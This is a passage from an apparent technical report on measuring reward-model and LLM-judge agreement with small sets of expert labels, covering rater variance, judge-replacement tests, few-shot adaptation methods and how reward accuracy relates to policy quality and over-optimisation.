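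Zhu and colleagues tried to rule out such factions among their designers by looking for circular majorities, in which most designers prefer image A to B, B to C and C to A. These occurred on 6 to 15% of prompts, depending on the criterion, compared with 21% for random rankings. The lower rates are evidence of some shared taste, but they don't rule out two factions. If three designers shared one ranking and two shared another, the majority would always match the ranking of the three, so there would be no circular majorities.

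Resnick and colleagues recommend scoring a model against one rater at a time and averaging the results, rather than scoring it against the majority. Suppose that 60% of people would accept each of a set of answers, and a model accepts them all. It would score about 60% on average against individual raters, but nearly 100% against the majority of a large panel. Scoring against individuals also gives more weight to answers that most raters agree on, where a wrong choice disappoints more people. Resnick and colleagues make an exception for tasks where someone can eventually check the objective truth, for example with a biopsy, because that truth is a better reference than the raters' labels.

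The TASTE network's accuracies on the 5–0, 4–1 and 3–2 pairs imply that it agrees with a randomly chosen designer on about 56% of pairs, slightly less than the 58% for another designer.

### Why more pairs can't replace more raters

If experts have different standards, a reward model's agreement rate depends partly on who did the labelling. Suppose the rate varies between experts with a standard deviation of 5 points. With three experts, the choice of people adds a standard error of 5/√3, or 2.9 points, however many pairs they label. The sampling of 300 pairs contributes 2.4 points. The two combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

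| Experts | Pairs | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 300 | 3.8 points | ±7.4 points |
| 3 | 3,000 | 3.0 points | ±5.9 points |
| 10 | 300 | 2.9 points | ±5.7 points |

Ten experts sharing 300 pairs would give a slightly more precise result than three experts sharing 3,000. Even these margins assume that the team knows how much experts vary, which it can't learn reliably from three people.

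Published intervals usually leave out the error that comes from the choice of labelers. Philipp and colleagues state that their intervals reflect the choice of questions, with the panel of ten physicians held fixed. Jafari and colleagues report an interval of 0.245 to 0.293 for their overall intraclass correlation and call the estimate stable. It is stable for the three psychiatrists in their study, but another three might agree much more or much less.

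### More pairs or more labels per pair

A team with a fixed number of labels must decide whether to label as many pairs as possible once or to collect several labels for each of fewer pairs. Simulation studies have reached opposite conclusions.

Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, recommend rating more documents once each, rather than fewer documents several times, when the number of ratings is fixed. They collected nearly 140,000 ratings of machine translations, with three professional translators rating every document. They simulated smaller studies by sampling from these ratings, and checked how often a repeat study preserved every significant difference between systems that the first had found. They also advise giving all systems' translations of a document to the same rater and dividing the work equally among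 raters. They warn that the best number of ratings may differ for other tasks.

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, often found that collecting many ratings per item helped. One of their datasets, DICES, has 350 conversations, each rated for safety by 123 people. They resampled the human ratings to create an artificial model, made a worse copy by randomly changing some of its responses, and looked for the smallest number of ratings needed to tell the two apart. For accuracy against the most common label, the best design used 40 ratings per conversation on DICES but only one per comment on a dataset of toxic comments. Measures that compare the whole spread of opinion needed 40 to 100 ratings per conversation on DICES. Two earlier simulation studies they summarise also favoured more ratings per item.

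Much of the conflict comes from what each study tries to measure. Let V be the variance of the agreement rate between pairs and W the variance between labels on the same pair. With N labels in total and k labels per pair, the variance of the average agreement rate is:

(k × V + W) / N

For a fixed number of labels, the error is smallest when each pair gets one label (k = 1). A second label on the same pair reduces only the label noise, while a label on a new pair also reduces the noise from sampling pairs. Several labels per answer are better if the aim is to predict how divided people are about each answer, because a single label contains no information about disagreement.

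Comparing two reward models takes fewer labels when each pair is labelled once than when several people label it and the majority vote is used. In the earlier example, with accuracies of 90% and 80% and a fifth of labels wrong, the team needed about 430 single labels. A majority of three experts would be wrong only about 10% of the time, which would reduce the number of pairs needed to about 240 but raise the number of labels to about 730. Majorities of five would take about 970 labels.

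The simulations by Pandita and colleagues also differ from the team's situation. Their artificial models gave as many responses per item as the human panel did, so more ratings per item also reduced the noise in the models' outputs. A reward model normally gives one preference per pair, so collecting more human ratings doesn't reduce the noise in its output.

It also matters to track who rated what. In the dataset of toxic comments, the same group of people rated all 20 comments in a batch. When the resampling kept these batches together, the number of ratings needed to detect the difference in accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. Treating the ratings as independent had overstated the strength of the evidence.

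This supports using many raters, but not necessarily many per pair. The team could have 30 experts label ten different pairs each, which keeps the advantage of 300 distinct pairs and relies less on any one person. Recruiting and training 30 specialists may be too expensive, but by the same reasoning, six raters are preferable to three.

The team still needs a few repeated labels to estimate the rater ceiling. It could label 180 pairs once and another 40 pairs three times, for 300 labels. If its experts agreed about as often as ClinAlign's, the team could estimate their agreement from the 40 pairs to within about 10 percentage points.

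### Tests for replacing a human rater

A rater ceiling is an estimate with its own error, so comparing a judge's score with it doesn't settle whether the judge can stand in for a person. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a formal procedure for deciding this. For each human rater, it compares, item by item, how well the judge and that rater agree with the remaining raters. The judge passes if, for at least half of the raters, a significance test shows that it falls short of the rater by less than a set tolerance, if at all.

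The test allows this shortfall because a model costs less than a human labeler. Calderon and colleagues suggest allowing 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers. At 0.2, a judge can pass even if the expert is the better match on 35% of items and the judge on only 20%, provided there are enough items to show that the gap is below 0.2. Passing therefore doesn't mean that the judge is as good as an expert. On MT-Bench, where experts choose the better of two conversations, none of the six models passed with plain instructions.

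This test compares the judge with each rater separately, so every rater has to label a good share of the items. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It takes three human labels per item, replaces one at random with the judge's label, and measures how much alpha falls. It repeats this on many resampled versions of the data. The judge passes if the fall is reliably smaller than 10% of the human disagreement, which is 1 − alpha. If the humans' alpha is 0.40, for example, the fall must be reliably smaller than 0.06.

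The margin grows as human agreement falls, and in simulations even a judge that answered at random began to pass the test when alpha was below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore advise using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. Most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs had an alpha below 0.2.

On real data, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset. Using each judge's best prompting method raised this to 95, but choosing the method on the same items reintroduces the winner's curse. On one image dataset that also had known correct labels, eight of the nine setups at least as accurate as a typical human passed, and none of the 36 less accurate setups did.

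Resnick and colleagues introduced rater equivalence, which rates a model with a number instead of a pass or fail. The number is the size of the smallest human panel whose combined label predicts another rater's label as well as the model does. A value of 2 means that the model predicts as well as a panel of two people. The estimate tends to be too high when there are few items.

| Method | Human labels per item | Items |
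|---|---|---|
| Alternative annotator test | At least 3 | 50–100 in most cases, or 100–150 with a margin of 0.1 |
| AltRA-Test | At least 3, from any raters | About 100, more when there are only two possible labels |
| Rater equivalence | One more than the largest panel to be compared | No fixed number |

The team can't use any of these methods on 300 pairs with one label each. To run either test on 100 pairs, it would need two more labels for each pair, which would take about 100 hours at the half hour per pair that ProMedical reported. It should also choose the judge using different pairs from the ones it uses for the test.

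## Experiments that build reward models from small label sets

A team can also use its labels to build or adapt a reward model. In 2022, a few hundred labels were far too few for this. That many can now improve a model that already judges well, but the improvement is often too small to confirm with a few hundred test labels.

### The threshold of 2,000 comparisons

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on varying amounts of data. Because human labels would have cost too much, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to label the comparisons. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, models of every size did little better than chance on held-out pairs. Above that number, all of them improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster.

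Training on the same data four times brought no improvement, but training on four times as much new data did, so the models lacked information, not training time. Labelling mistakes can't explain the failure either, because the larger model that labelled the data always marked the answer it scored higher as better. Surprisingly, the larger reward models didn't need much less data than the smaller ones to pass the threshold. Gao and colleagues warn that this contradicts some of their other findings and may be specific to their setup.

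These reward models started as GPT-3 language models that had not been trained to compare answers, so they had to learn this from the labels.

### Selecting a standard instead of teaching judgement

Many current language models can judge answers without any labels. Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, scores 74.4% on RewardBench 2, where guessing scores 25%. Llama-3.1-8B, an older model of the same size, scores 43.8%. When the starting model is good, the labels only need to identify which standard the experts use, out of those the model can already apply.

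Choosing between standards that a model can already apply takes far fewer labels. Suppose two standards disagree on 30% of pairs, or about 21 of 70 labelled pairs. Even if a fifth of the labels were wrong at random, the wrong standard would match more of those 21 labels than the right one only about one time in 1,000. With a hundred such alternatives, the chance that any of them would beat the right standard is at most about one in ten.

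Small differences between standards are much harder to detect. If the two standards disagreed on only 5% of pairs, three or four of the 70 labels would help distinguish them. With three such labels, the wrong standard would be chosen about one time in ten.

### A rubric from 70 pairs

*From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes Auto-Rubric, a method that turns preference pairs into written criteria without training a model. For each pair, a language model drafts criteria that explain why the chosen answer is better. A judge then applies the criteria to the same pair. If the judge picks the wrong answer, the language model revises the criteria, up to ten times.

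This produces many overlapping criteria, so the next step compresses them. An embedding model turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The method then builds up a core set by repeatedly adding the criterion that most increases the coding rate:

coding rate = ½ × log det(I + EᵀE / (ε² × m))

Here E contains the vectors, m is the number of criteria, ε is set to 0.5, I is the identity matrix and det is the determinant. The rate measures how varied the criteria are. For vectors of length one, a single criterion has a rate of 0.80. Adding an exact duplicate leaves the rate unchanged, while adding an unrelated criterion raises it to 1.10.

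The method works through the pairs in batches of ten and stops when two batches in a row add almost nothing. In the main experiment it stopped after 70 pairs, with about 60 criteria. A final step grouped these under five headings, such as factual accuracy and clarity.

With this rubric, Qwen3-8B's score on RewardBench 2 rose from 74.4% to 80.9%. The gains were smaller on three other benchmarks: 0.6 points on RewardBench, 1.4 on RM-Bench and 2.6 on JudgeBench. Xie and colleagues stress that the rubric-guided judge beat the 78.2% scored by a reward model of the same size trained on 26 million pairs. But another 8-billion-parameter reward model from the same family scored 86.5%.

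It is unclear how much of the gain came from the labels. A judging prompt written by hand for the chat benchmark Arena-Hard used none of the 70 labels, yet it achieved more than two thirds of the gain, bringing Qwen3-8B to 78.9%. With the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, this prompt beat the learned rubric on RewardBench 2 by 2.4 and 1.0 points. But the rubric had the higher average across all four benchmarks with all three models.

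The source of the labels also made little difference. Rubrics learned from GPT-4's preferences brought Qwen3-8B to 80.5%, almost the same score as with rubrics learned from human preferences. This suggests that the rubrics mostly prompted the judge to apply widely shared rules, such as checking facts and following instructions. A specialist team needs its labels to convey what is particular to its experts' judgment, and this experiment didn't test whether they can.

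### Steering a model's activations

*Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) describes a method that changes a model's internal signals but not its weights. The method runs the model on labelled examples and records the average output of each attention head at the end of the prompt. Attention heads are the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. The method then searches for the heads most useful for judging. To score a new answer, it replaces the outputs of those heads with the recorded averages, asks the model whether the answer meets the criterion, and uses the probability of "Yes" as the score.

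The method raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on RewardBench from 72.0% to 77.2%. The paper reports using 130 examples, but it set aside the first 130 from each of the benchmark's four categories, or up to 520 in total, and tested on the other 2,465 pairs. Fine-tuning the same model with LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights, reached 73.6% with 130 examples.

Most of the improvement required very few labels. Accuracy was 76.1% with 12 examples, 76.7% with 20, 76.0% with 40 and 76.9% with 80. Because accuracy changed so little as examples were added, they seem to have helped the model understand the task but taught it little about individual preferences.

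A second experiment tested whether labels could reverse a model's preference for long-winded summaries. In each pair, the better answer was a short human summary and the worse one was a deliberately long-winded summary. The unadapted model picked the short summary 1.4% of the time. After steering with 80 labelled pairs, it did so on 78.4% of 920 test pairs. Including eight labelled examples in the prompt instead of steering raised the rate to only 8.7%.

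The result shows that 80 labels can reverse a strong preference when the correction is simple. But the longer answer was always worse, so a model that picked the shorter answer regardless of quality would have scored close to 100%. A medical team might need a model that penalizes padding but still rewards a longer answer for including a necessary warning. This experiment can't show whether 80 labels would be enough to train that model.

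The method also requires access to the model's internals, which rules out models that a team can use only through a company's interface.

### Adapting a judge with 200 to 500 labels

*JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) first trained a general judge and then adapted it to particular fields. Several large models discussed about 20,000 human-labeled pairs from Chatbot Arena. The researchers kept roughly 8,500 discussions that matched the human verdict and used them to train Qwen3-14B to write such a discussion itself before giving a verdict.

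To adapt the judge, they had the panel of large models discuss new labelled pairs, again kept only the discussions that reached the correct verdict, and fine-tuned the judge on 200 to 500 of them. The fine-tuning took about five minutes per field. Accuracy rose by 3.5 points on JudgeBench, 2.0 on RewardBench, 2.5 on RM-Bench and 1.1 on the Chatbot Arena pairs that Frick and colleagues collected.

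The 200 to 500 labels are those left after filtering. If the panel misjudged a quarter of the pairs, a team would need 400 expert labels to end up with 300. The labels in this experiment also weren't all expert preferences. Some source datasets provided only correct answers, so the researchers had another language model write wrong ones to complete the pairs.

The measured gain from the earlier, larger training stage depends on how the original model is tested. Qian and colleagues report that Qwen3-14B scored 72.3% on RM-Bench originally and 87.5% after training on the discussions. Xie and colleagues, who let the original model reason before answering, measured it at 87.7%. The two groups may have scored the benchmark differently, but the gap between their results for the original model is large enough that a team should try a good prompt with reasoning before training.

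### Recalibrating a judge's scores

A cheaper option leaves the judge unchanged and corrects its probabilities. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, convert the judge's probabilities for each verdict into a single score and then fit a regression that predicts the human label from that score. With only two possible verdicts, and s as the log-odds that the judge gives to answer A, the corrected probability is:

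P(human prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × s))

A small sample can be enough because the labels determine only two numbers, a and b. Suppose a judge's confidence tends to be 95% when humans agree with it only 80% of the time. Setting a to 0 and b to 0.47 turns that 95% into 80%.

This correction improves the calibration of the judge's probabilities but doesn't change which answer it ranks higher, as long as a is 0 and b is positive. A nonzero a can correct a bias towards whichever answer comes first, which can change some close verdicts. If ties are allowed, the correction can also move the boundaries between a tie and a win. Apart from these two cases, recalibration won't raise an agreement rate.

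Maia Polo and colleagues tested the method on six judges with 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320 labels, and repeated each test with ten random draws. The test sets contained up to about 1,000 pairs from Chatbot Arena and 550 ratings from a second benchmark. On average, recalibration improved accuracy, calibration and the fit to human labels, but the paper shows the gains only in charts. In a smaller test with one judge and one draw, adding up to 80 labelled examples to the prompt helped only slightly.

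The regression can also include features of the answers, such as length or bold text, to identify where judges and people differ, but this needs more data. With a tenth of the Chatbot Arena sample, or at most 500 pairs, the method found only 8% of the differences it found with the full sample. With a tenth of the other benchmark, about 280 ratings, it found 14%. The team could therefore use its 300 labels to correct an overconfident judge, but probably couldn't use them to learn why the judge disagrees with the experts.

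### Choosing which pairs to label

The previous methods start from a fixed set of labelled pairs. Active learning instead uses the labels collected so far to choose which pair to label next, in order to get more out of a labelling budget.

A common approach is to label the pair whose score difference is most uncertain. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that this wastes labels on pairs whose winner is already clear. Suppose the current estimate of A's lead over B is 2.0 ± 1.5 on one pair and 0.2 ± 0.6 on another. The first estimate is less precise, but A is ahead across its whole range. On the second pair, either answer could be better. Their simpler method therefore selects the pair with the largest value of:

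remaining uncertainty = margin of error − size of the estimated lead

The first pair gets −0.5 and the second 0.4, so the second goes to the expert.

Zhao and Jun prove that the new rule can save many labels in an extreme case. Suppose a reward model has to learn ten independent features of answers, nine with a clear effect of size 1 and one with a weak effect of 0.1. Always labelling the most uncertain pair takes on the order of 10/0.1² = 1,000 labels. Random selection would take about as many, because it also spreads labels evenly over the features. The new rule needs on the order of 10 + 1/0.1² = 110. These figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors, so only the contrast between them is meaningful. Zhao and Jun also report that their methods outperformed existing ones on real and synthetic preference data.

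The proof assumes the features are known in advance and the labels follow the Bradley–Terry formula. Its definition of success also requires ordering every pair correctly, however close the two answers are. A specialist team may care little about near-ties, which are also the pairs experts are likely to disagree on most often.

Actively selected pairs also make a poor test set because they are harder than ordinary pairs, so a reward model's agreement rate on them would probably be too low. A team that selects its training pairs actively should draw its test pairs at random.

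### The test labels behind a 70-label result

The experiments tuned their models on few labels but tested them on many more.

| Method | Labels for tuning | Test items | Accuracy before and after | Repeated draws of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-Rubric with Qwen3-8B | 70 | 1,865 (RewardBench 2) | 74.4% → 80.9% | Five |
| Activation steering with Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Up to 520 | 2,465 (RewardBench) | 72.0% → 77.2% | None reported |
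| JudgePanel | 200–500 | 620 (JudgeBench) | 74.5% → 77.9% | None reported |
| JudgePanel | 200–500 | 2,985 (RewardBench) | 91.3% → 93.3% | None reported |
| JudgePanel | 200–500 | 16,038 (Chatbot Arena) | 45.6% → 46.7% | None reported |
| Recalibration of six judges | 20–320 | Up to about 1,000 (Chatbot Arena) | Improved, figures not listed | Ten |

A specialist team has no benchmark like RewardBench 2 for its own field. If it used 70 of its 300 labels to develop a rubric, it would have 230 left for testing. Suppose the rubric truly raised the judge's agreement with human labels by 6.5 points, as on RewardBench 2, and changed the judge's verdict on 20% of pairs. The team would have only about a 60% chance of getting a statistically significant result.

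A few hundred test labels are too few to detect smaller gains reliably. Detecting a 2-point improvement, like JudgePanel's on RewardBench, with 80% power would take about 1,960 test labels even if only 10% of pairs were discordant. JudgePanel's 3.5-point gain on JudgeBench is borderline, because the margin of error with 620 pairs and 20% discordance is also 3.5 points.

Researchers also used the large benchmarks to design the methods. Xie and colleagues compared three language models as rubric writers and chose the one whose rubrics worked best across judges on RewardBench 2, the same benchmark they used for their headline result. With 1,865 test items, choosing the best of three inflates the score by less than a point. A team that chose among three models using 230 pairs could inflate it by about 1.8 points, assuming 20% discordance.

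### Repeated runs

Two reward models trained on the same labels can still differ, because training usually involves random choices such as the order of the pairs and the starting values of new weights. Using a different sample of labels adds more variation. These experiments provide little information about either source of variation. Gao and colleagues averaged some of their results over several runs but did not report the spread, and the results for JudgePanel and activation steering are single figures.

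Xie and colleagues repeated the whole rubric-building process five times, with a different sample of pairs each time. Qwen3-8B's score on RewardBench 2 averaged 80.8% with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, compared with 0.2 for repeated runs without a rubric, so the choice of pairs mattered little. On JudgeBench the standard deviation was 0.3 points, or at most two pairs out of 620, which is surprisingly small for a judge that samples its answers at random. All five samples came from one large collection of general chat, where most pairs probably reflect the same few principles. Samples from a specialist field could differ more.

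The team can measure variation between runs without new labels by training the reward model several times and comparing the runs' choices on a large set of unlabelled pairs. If two runs pick different answers on 10% of pairs, one of them must be wrong on each of those pairs, so their average error rate is at least 5%. The team shouldn't simply keep the run that does best on its 300 labels, because picking the best of several runs inflates the winner's score. With five equally good runs, any two of which disagree on 10% of pairs, the inflation would be about 1.5 points.

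### Flipped labels

Random labelling mistakes slow training but don't necessarily change which answer the reward model ranks higher. Suppose experts prefer answer A to answer B 95% of the time. If a random fifth of the labels are flipped, 77% still favour A. A Bradley–Terry model with unlimited data would then score A 1.2 higher than B instead of 2.9 higher, but it would still rank A first. The same holds for every pair as long as fewer than half the labels are flipped.

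Flipping labels does a lot of harm when data is limited, because flipping a share f of them leaves each label with at most (1 − 2f)² as much information as before. When a fifth of labels are flipped, 300 labels carry at most as much information as 108 clean ones.

Methods that learn from each label separately may be more vulnerable to labelling mistakes. Auto-Rubric revises its criteria until they reproduce the label, whether or not the label is right. On the human-labelled data, it eventually found criteria that reproduced 95.8% of labels. If 10% of those labels were mistakes, it must have reproduced more than half of the mistakes. The compression step might not remove the resulting criteria, because it favours criteria that differ from the rest.

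JudgePanel discards every label that its panel of models disagrees with. This removes many mistakes, but also the labels where the expert was right and the models were wrong.

### Standards that contradict the model's habits

A small label set is most likely to fail when the experts' standard conflicts with what the starting model already prefers. If the experts and the panel disagreed on 75 of 300 pairs for good reasons, JudgePanel's filter would discard all 75 and train the judge on the other 225, from which the judge had least to learn.

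The length experiment shows that a few dozen labels can overturn a habit when one simple rule covers every pair. But specialist standards often consist of many rules that each apply only occasionally. A rule that matters on one pair in 50 has a 24% chance of not appearing in a sample of 70 pairs. If it appears only once, neither a person nor a model can easily distinguish it from a labelling mistake.

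*Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* argues that few-shot methods work best on well-defined tasks such as safety and less well on varied ones such as mathematics, but its results support this on only one of two benchmarks. On a benchmark that combines images and text, steering raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy by 18.5 points on safety and 2.6 on mathematics. On the text-only RewardBench, steering raised it by 2.1 points on safety and 8.2 on reasoning. How well defined a task sounds therefore doesn't reliably predict how many labels it needs.

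Labels can still help where existing models judge badly, as they did for the network that Zhu and colleagues trained on designers' votes.

Before building anything, the team could examine the 69 pairs on which its best candidate and the experts disagree. A second expert could label them without seeing the first label. At half an hour per pair, this would take about 35 hours. If the second expert usually agrees with the first, the candidate is probably missing part of the field's standard, and the team can look for a rule that these pairs share. If the second expert agrees with the first only about half the time, many of the pairs are probably close calls or mistakes, and training on them would teach little. The team shouldn't use the new labels to revise the 77% agreement rate, because checking only the disagreements can raise that rate but never lower it.

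## Experiments that optimise a policy against a reward model

The team picked the reward model that agreed with its experts most often, but its goal is a good policy. To test whether the most accurate reward model also produces the best policy, researchers optimise the same language model against several reward models and compare the results. Accuracy predicts policy quality fairly well when the reward model only picks among finished answers, but much less well when it trains the policy.

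### Best-of-N, reinforcement learning and divergence

Best-of-N selection picks the highest-scoring of N finished answers without changing the language model. Reinforcement learning repeatedly adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A common algorithm for this is proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

Both methods move the policy away from its starting point, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far. For each answer the new policy writes, divide its probability under the new policy by its probability under the old one and take the natural logarithm. The average of these logarithms is the divergence, in units called nats. An unchanged policy has a divergence of 0. For best-of-N, researchers use the formula:

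divergence = ln N − (N − 1) / N

The divergence is 1.8 nats for the best of 16 answers and 5.9 for the best of 1,000. It grows slowly because each further nat requires almost three times as many answers. Gao and colleagues found that in reinforcement learning the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so training can move a policy much further from its starting point.

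Most of these experiments follow Gao and colleagues in using a separate "gold" reward model in place of human judges, so they can't detect problems that come from the human labels.

### Accuracy and regret

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter language model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Each reward model took a turn as the gold standard, with the other nine as candidates. For each candidate, they optimised one policy against the candidate and another against the gold model, using the same settings, and calculated:

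share of gain achieved = gold-score gain using the candidate / gold-score gain using the gold model

The shortfall is called regret. The rank correlation between a candidate's accuracy and its policy's result was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. Wen and colleagues also scored the rank of the most accurate candidate's policy, giving 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. The average score was 0.63 for best-of-N and 0.52 for PPO, compared with an expected 0.31 for picking one of the nine candidates at random. Choosing by accuracy was therefore much better than guessing but often missed the best policy. Candidates with similar accuracy sometimes had very different regret.

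These candidates differed only in how many training labels were flipped. A team's candidates also differ in their base model, training data and instructions, so accuracy may be a weaker predictor for them.

How well accuracy predicted results also depended on the test pairs. For best-of-N, the most informative pairs set a middling answer against a poor one. For PPO, which pushes the policy towards the top of the range, they set an excellent answer against a middling one. Testing on prompts from the same subject also improved predictions for best-of-N. Accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with best-of-N results in mathematics, compared with 0.29 for accuracy on chat prompts. With PPO, the correlation for mathematics prompts was only 0.15. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) similarly reports that a benchmark built for personalised answers predicted best-of-N and PPO results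 on that task better than other benchmarks did.

In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) found a weaker link between accuracy and the gain in gold score. They trained four small language models against each of 13 reward models, with three runs per combination. The correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. With only 13 reward models, the 95% interval around 0.4 runs from about −0.2 to 0.8, so the result is compatible with the 0.61 that Wen and colleagues found for PPO, but also with no relationship.

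Shang and colleagues explain the weak relationship by showing that some scoring errors barely affect training. The algorithm reinforces answers that score above the policy's current average. If two answers both score below that average, ranking them in the wrong order does little harm. Errors on answers the policy almost never writes also have little effect.

An error in the reward model can even help the policy improve. In one of their simulations, the best answer was worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all the others −1. When the mediocre answer was much more likely at the start, the policy settled on it and took a long time to switch to the best one. When the reward model wrongly gave the mediocre answer −1, the policy learned the best answer without settling on the mediocre one first. Shang and colleagues therefore tried a version of accuracy that ignores a wrong ranking when the worse answer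 scores below the policy's average. It usually predicted the results better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with them also stayed below 0.4.

The link can be strong in other settings. *RoboReward* (2026) found that more accurate reward models led to clearly better policies in simulated robot tasks.

### Seventeen reward models and one policy

Malik and colleagues used PPO to train the same policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, against each of 17 reward models. Before training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. The table shows five of the reward models. The last two columns average different sets of tasks, so scores can be compared only within a column.

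| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy, highest benchmark score | 68.5 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| On-policy, eighth-highest | 55.5 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| On-policy, tenth-highest | 41.4 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
| On-policy, lowest | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Off-policy, highest benchmark score | 72.6 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

On-policy data usually means answers written by the policy being trained, and off-policy data means answers from elsewhere. Malik and colleagues apply the terms to reward models. Their on-policy reward models started from the same model family as the policy and were trained on similar prompts. Their off-policy reward models started from a different model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, or were trained only on other prompts.

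The top eight on-policy reward models scored between 55.5 and 68.5 on the benchmark, but the policies trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The correlation between benchmark score and policy score is about −0.2 for these eight models and 0.88 for all 12 on-policy models, which include three very poor ones.

Restricted range explains part of this difference. When reward models have similar accuracy, the correlation is weaker because accuracy explains little of the variation in results, while other causes still contribute as much as before. A correlation of 0.8 would fall to about 0.32 if the spread in accuracy shrank to a quarter of its size and nothing else changed. The team's eight candidates also cover a narrow range, with agreement rates between 68% and 77%.

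The benefit of accuracy also seems to level off, so restricted range is only part of the explanation. The reward model at 55.5 produced the best policy of all, whereas a straight line through all 12 models would put its policy nearly 4 points below the one trained with the reward model at 68.5. Each policy score is also the best of several training checkpoints and settings, so differences of about a point could easily be luck.

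Whether the reward model suited the policy mattered more. The reward model with the highest benchmark score was also the best at picking among 16 answers, but training against it raised the policy's score by only 0.4 points, compared with 6.6 for the best policy. Malik and colleagues also found the gap in a second training setting, but they didn't establish its cause. They advise teams to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own model instead of using the published reward model directly. The recipes in the experiments used large public preference datasets and needed no expert labels.

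These experiments did not train policies against prompted judges, so it is unclear whether a judge from a different family has the same weakness. The team's 300 pairs can't settle this, since an unsuitable reward model can still have a high agreement rate on them. A short training run with each of the two or three best candidates would be more informative.

### Selecting answers across prompts

Filtering training data also requires scores that are comparable across prompts, which agreement rates don't measure. A team that wants to keep the best 30% of answers to thousands of different prompts has to compare the score of an answer about asthma with the score of an answer about a broken wrist. A preference pair only compares answers to the same prompt, so adding 5 to every asthma score would leave the agreement rate unchanged, but it could fill the selection with answers about asthma.

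Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, trained otherwise identical reward models on answers that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. One version learned only the differences between answers to the same prompt, while another also learned each prompt's average rating. At 1.7 billion parameters, the first version ranked answers to the same prompt slightly more accurately (76.1% against 75.3%). But when each version selected the best 30% of answers to 1,123 new prompts, the first version's selection had an average rating 0.118 points lower (95% interval 0.072 to 0.160). Its selection had the lower average in all five repeated runs and with a smaller model.

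Published reward models carry some information about differences between prompts. On another set of prompts, six of these models selected answers with average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for random selection. Removing each prompt's average score lowered the selected answers' average ratings by 0.07 to 0.33 points. We don't know whether better selection also produces a better model. A preliminary fine-tuning comparison found no difference between data filtered with and without these averages. A team that plans to filter data should ask its experts to rate some answers on a common scale, because preference pairs can't test how well a reward model filters data.

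### Over-optimisation

Even a suitable reward model stops helping if the team optimises too hard. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the reward model's own score kept rising while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the divergence, they found that these curves fit the gold score:

best-of-N: gain = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (α − β × ln d)

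Here α describes how fast true quality improves at first, and β describes how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the divergence is four times as large as at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

Random scoring errors alone would not produce such a peak. Suppose the reward model's score is true quality plus unrelated noise, and both follow a normal curve. If r is the correlation between score and quality, then:

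accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

share of a rise in score that is real = r²

At 77% accuracy, r is 0.75 and 56% of any rise in score reflects a real gain in quality. At 72% accuracy, that share is 41%. In this idealised case, the more accurate reward model always produces the better policy, and further optimisation never lowers true quality.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were better throughout its training data, the model may keep giving longer answers higher scores even when the extra length no longer helps.

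A reward model's accuracy doesn't show how soon optimising against it will lower true quality. Wen and colleagues found that optimising harder caused almost no fall in true quality with one gold model, but with another, nearly every candidate caused a noticeable fall, although the candidates' accuracies were similar. A good best-of-N result doesn't guarantee that a reward model is safe to train against either. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), three reward models performed about equally well in best-of-N selection, but policies trained with PPO against two of them quickly got worse.

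### A scaling law for data and optimisation

With more comparisons to learn from, a reward model can withstand more optimisation, but Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M training comparisons and a divergence budget of K nats, the attainable gain in true quality grows roughly as:

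√(the smaller of ln M and K)

The logarithm comes from picking the best of a limited set of answers. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, so the labels can at most identify the best of those. If true quality follows a normal curve, the shortcut used earlier for the best of several candidates puts the best of 2M answers about √(2 ln 2M) standard deviations above average. A policy that has moved by K nats can do about as well as picking the best of e^K answers, so the divergence budget sets a similar limit of about √(2K) standard deviations, and the smaller of the two limits applies.

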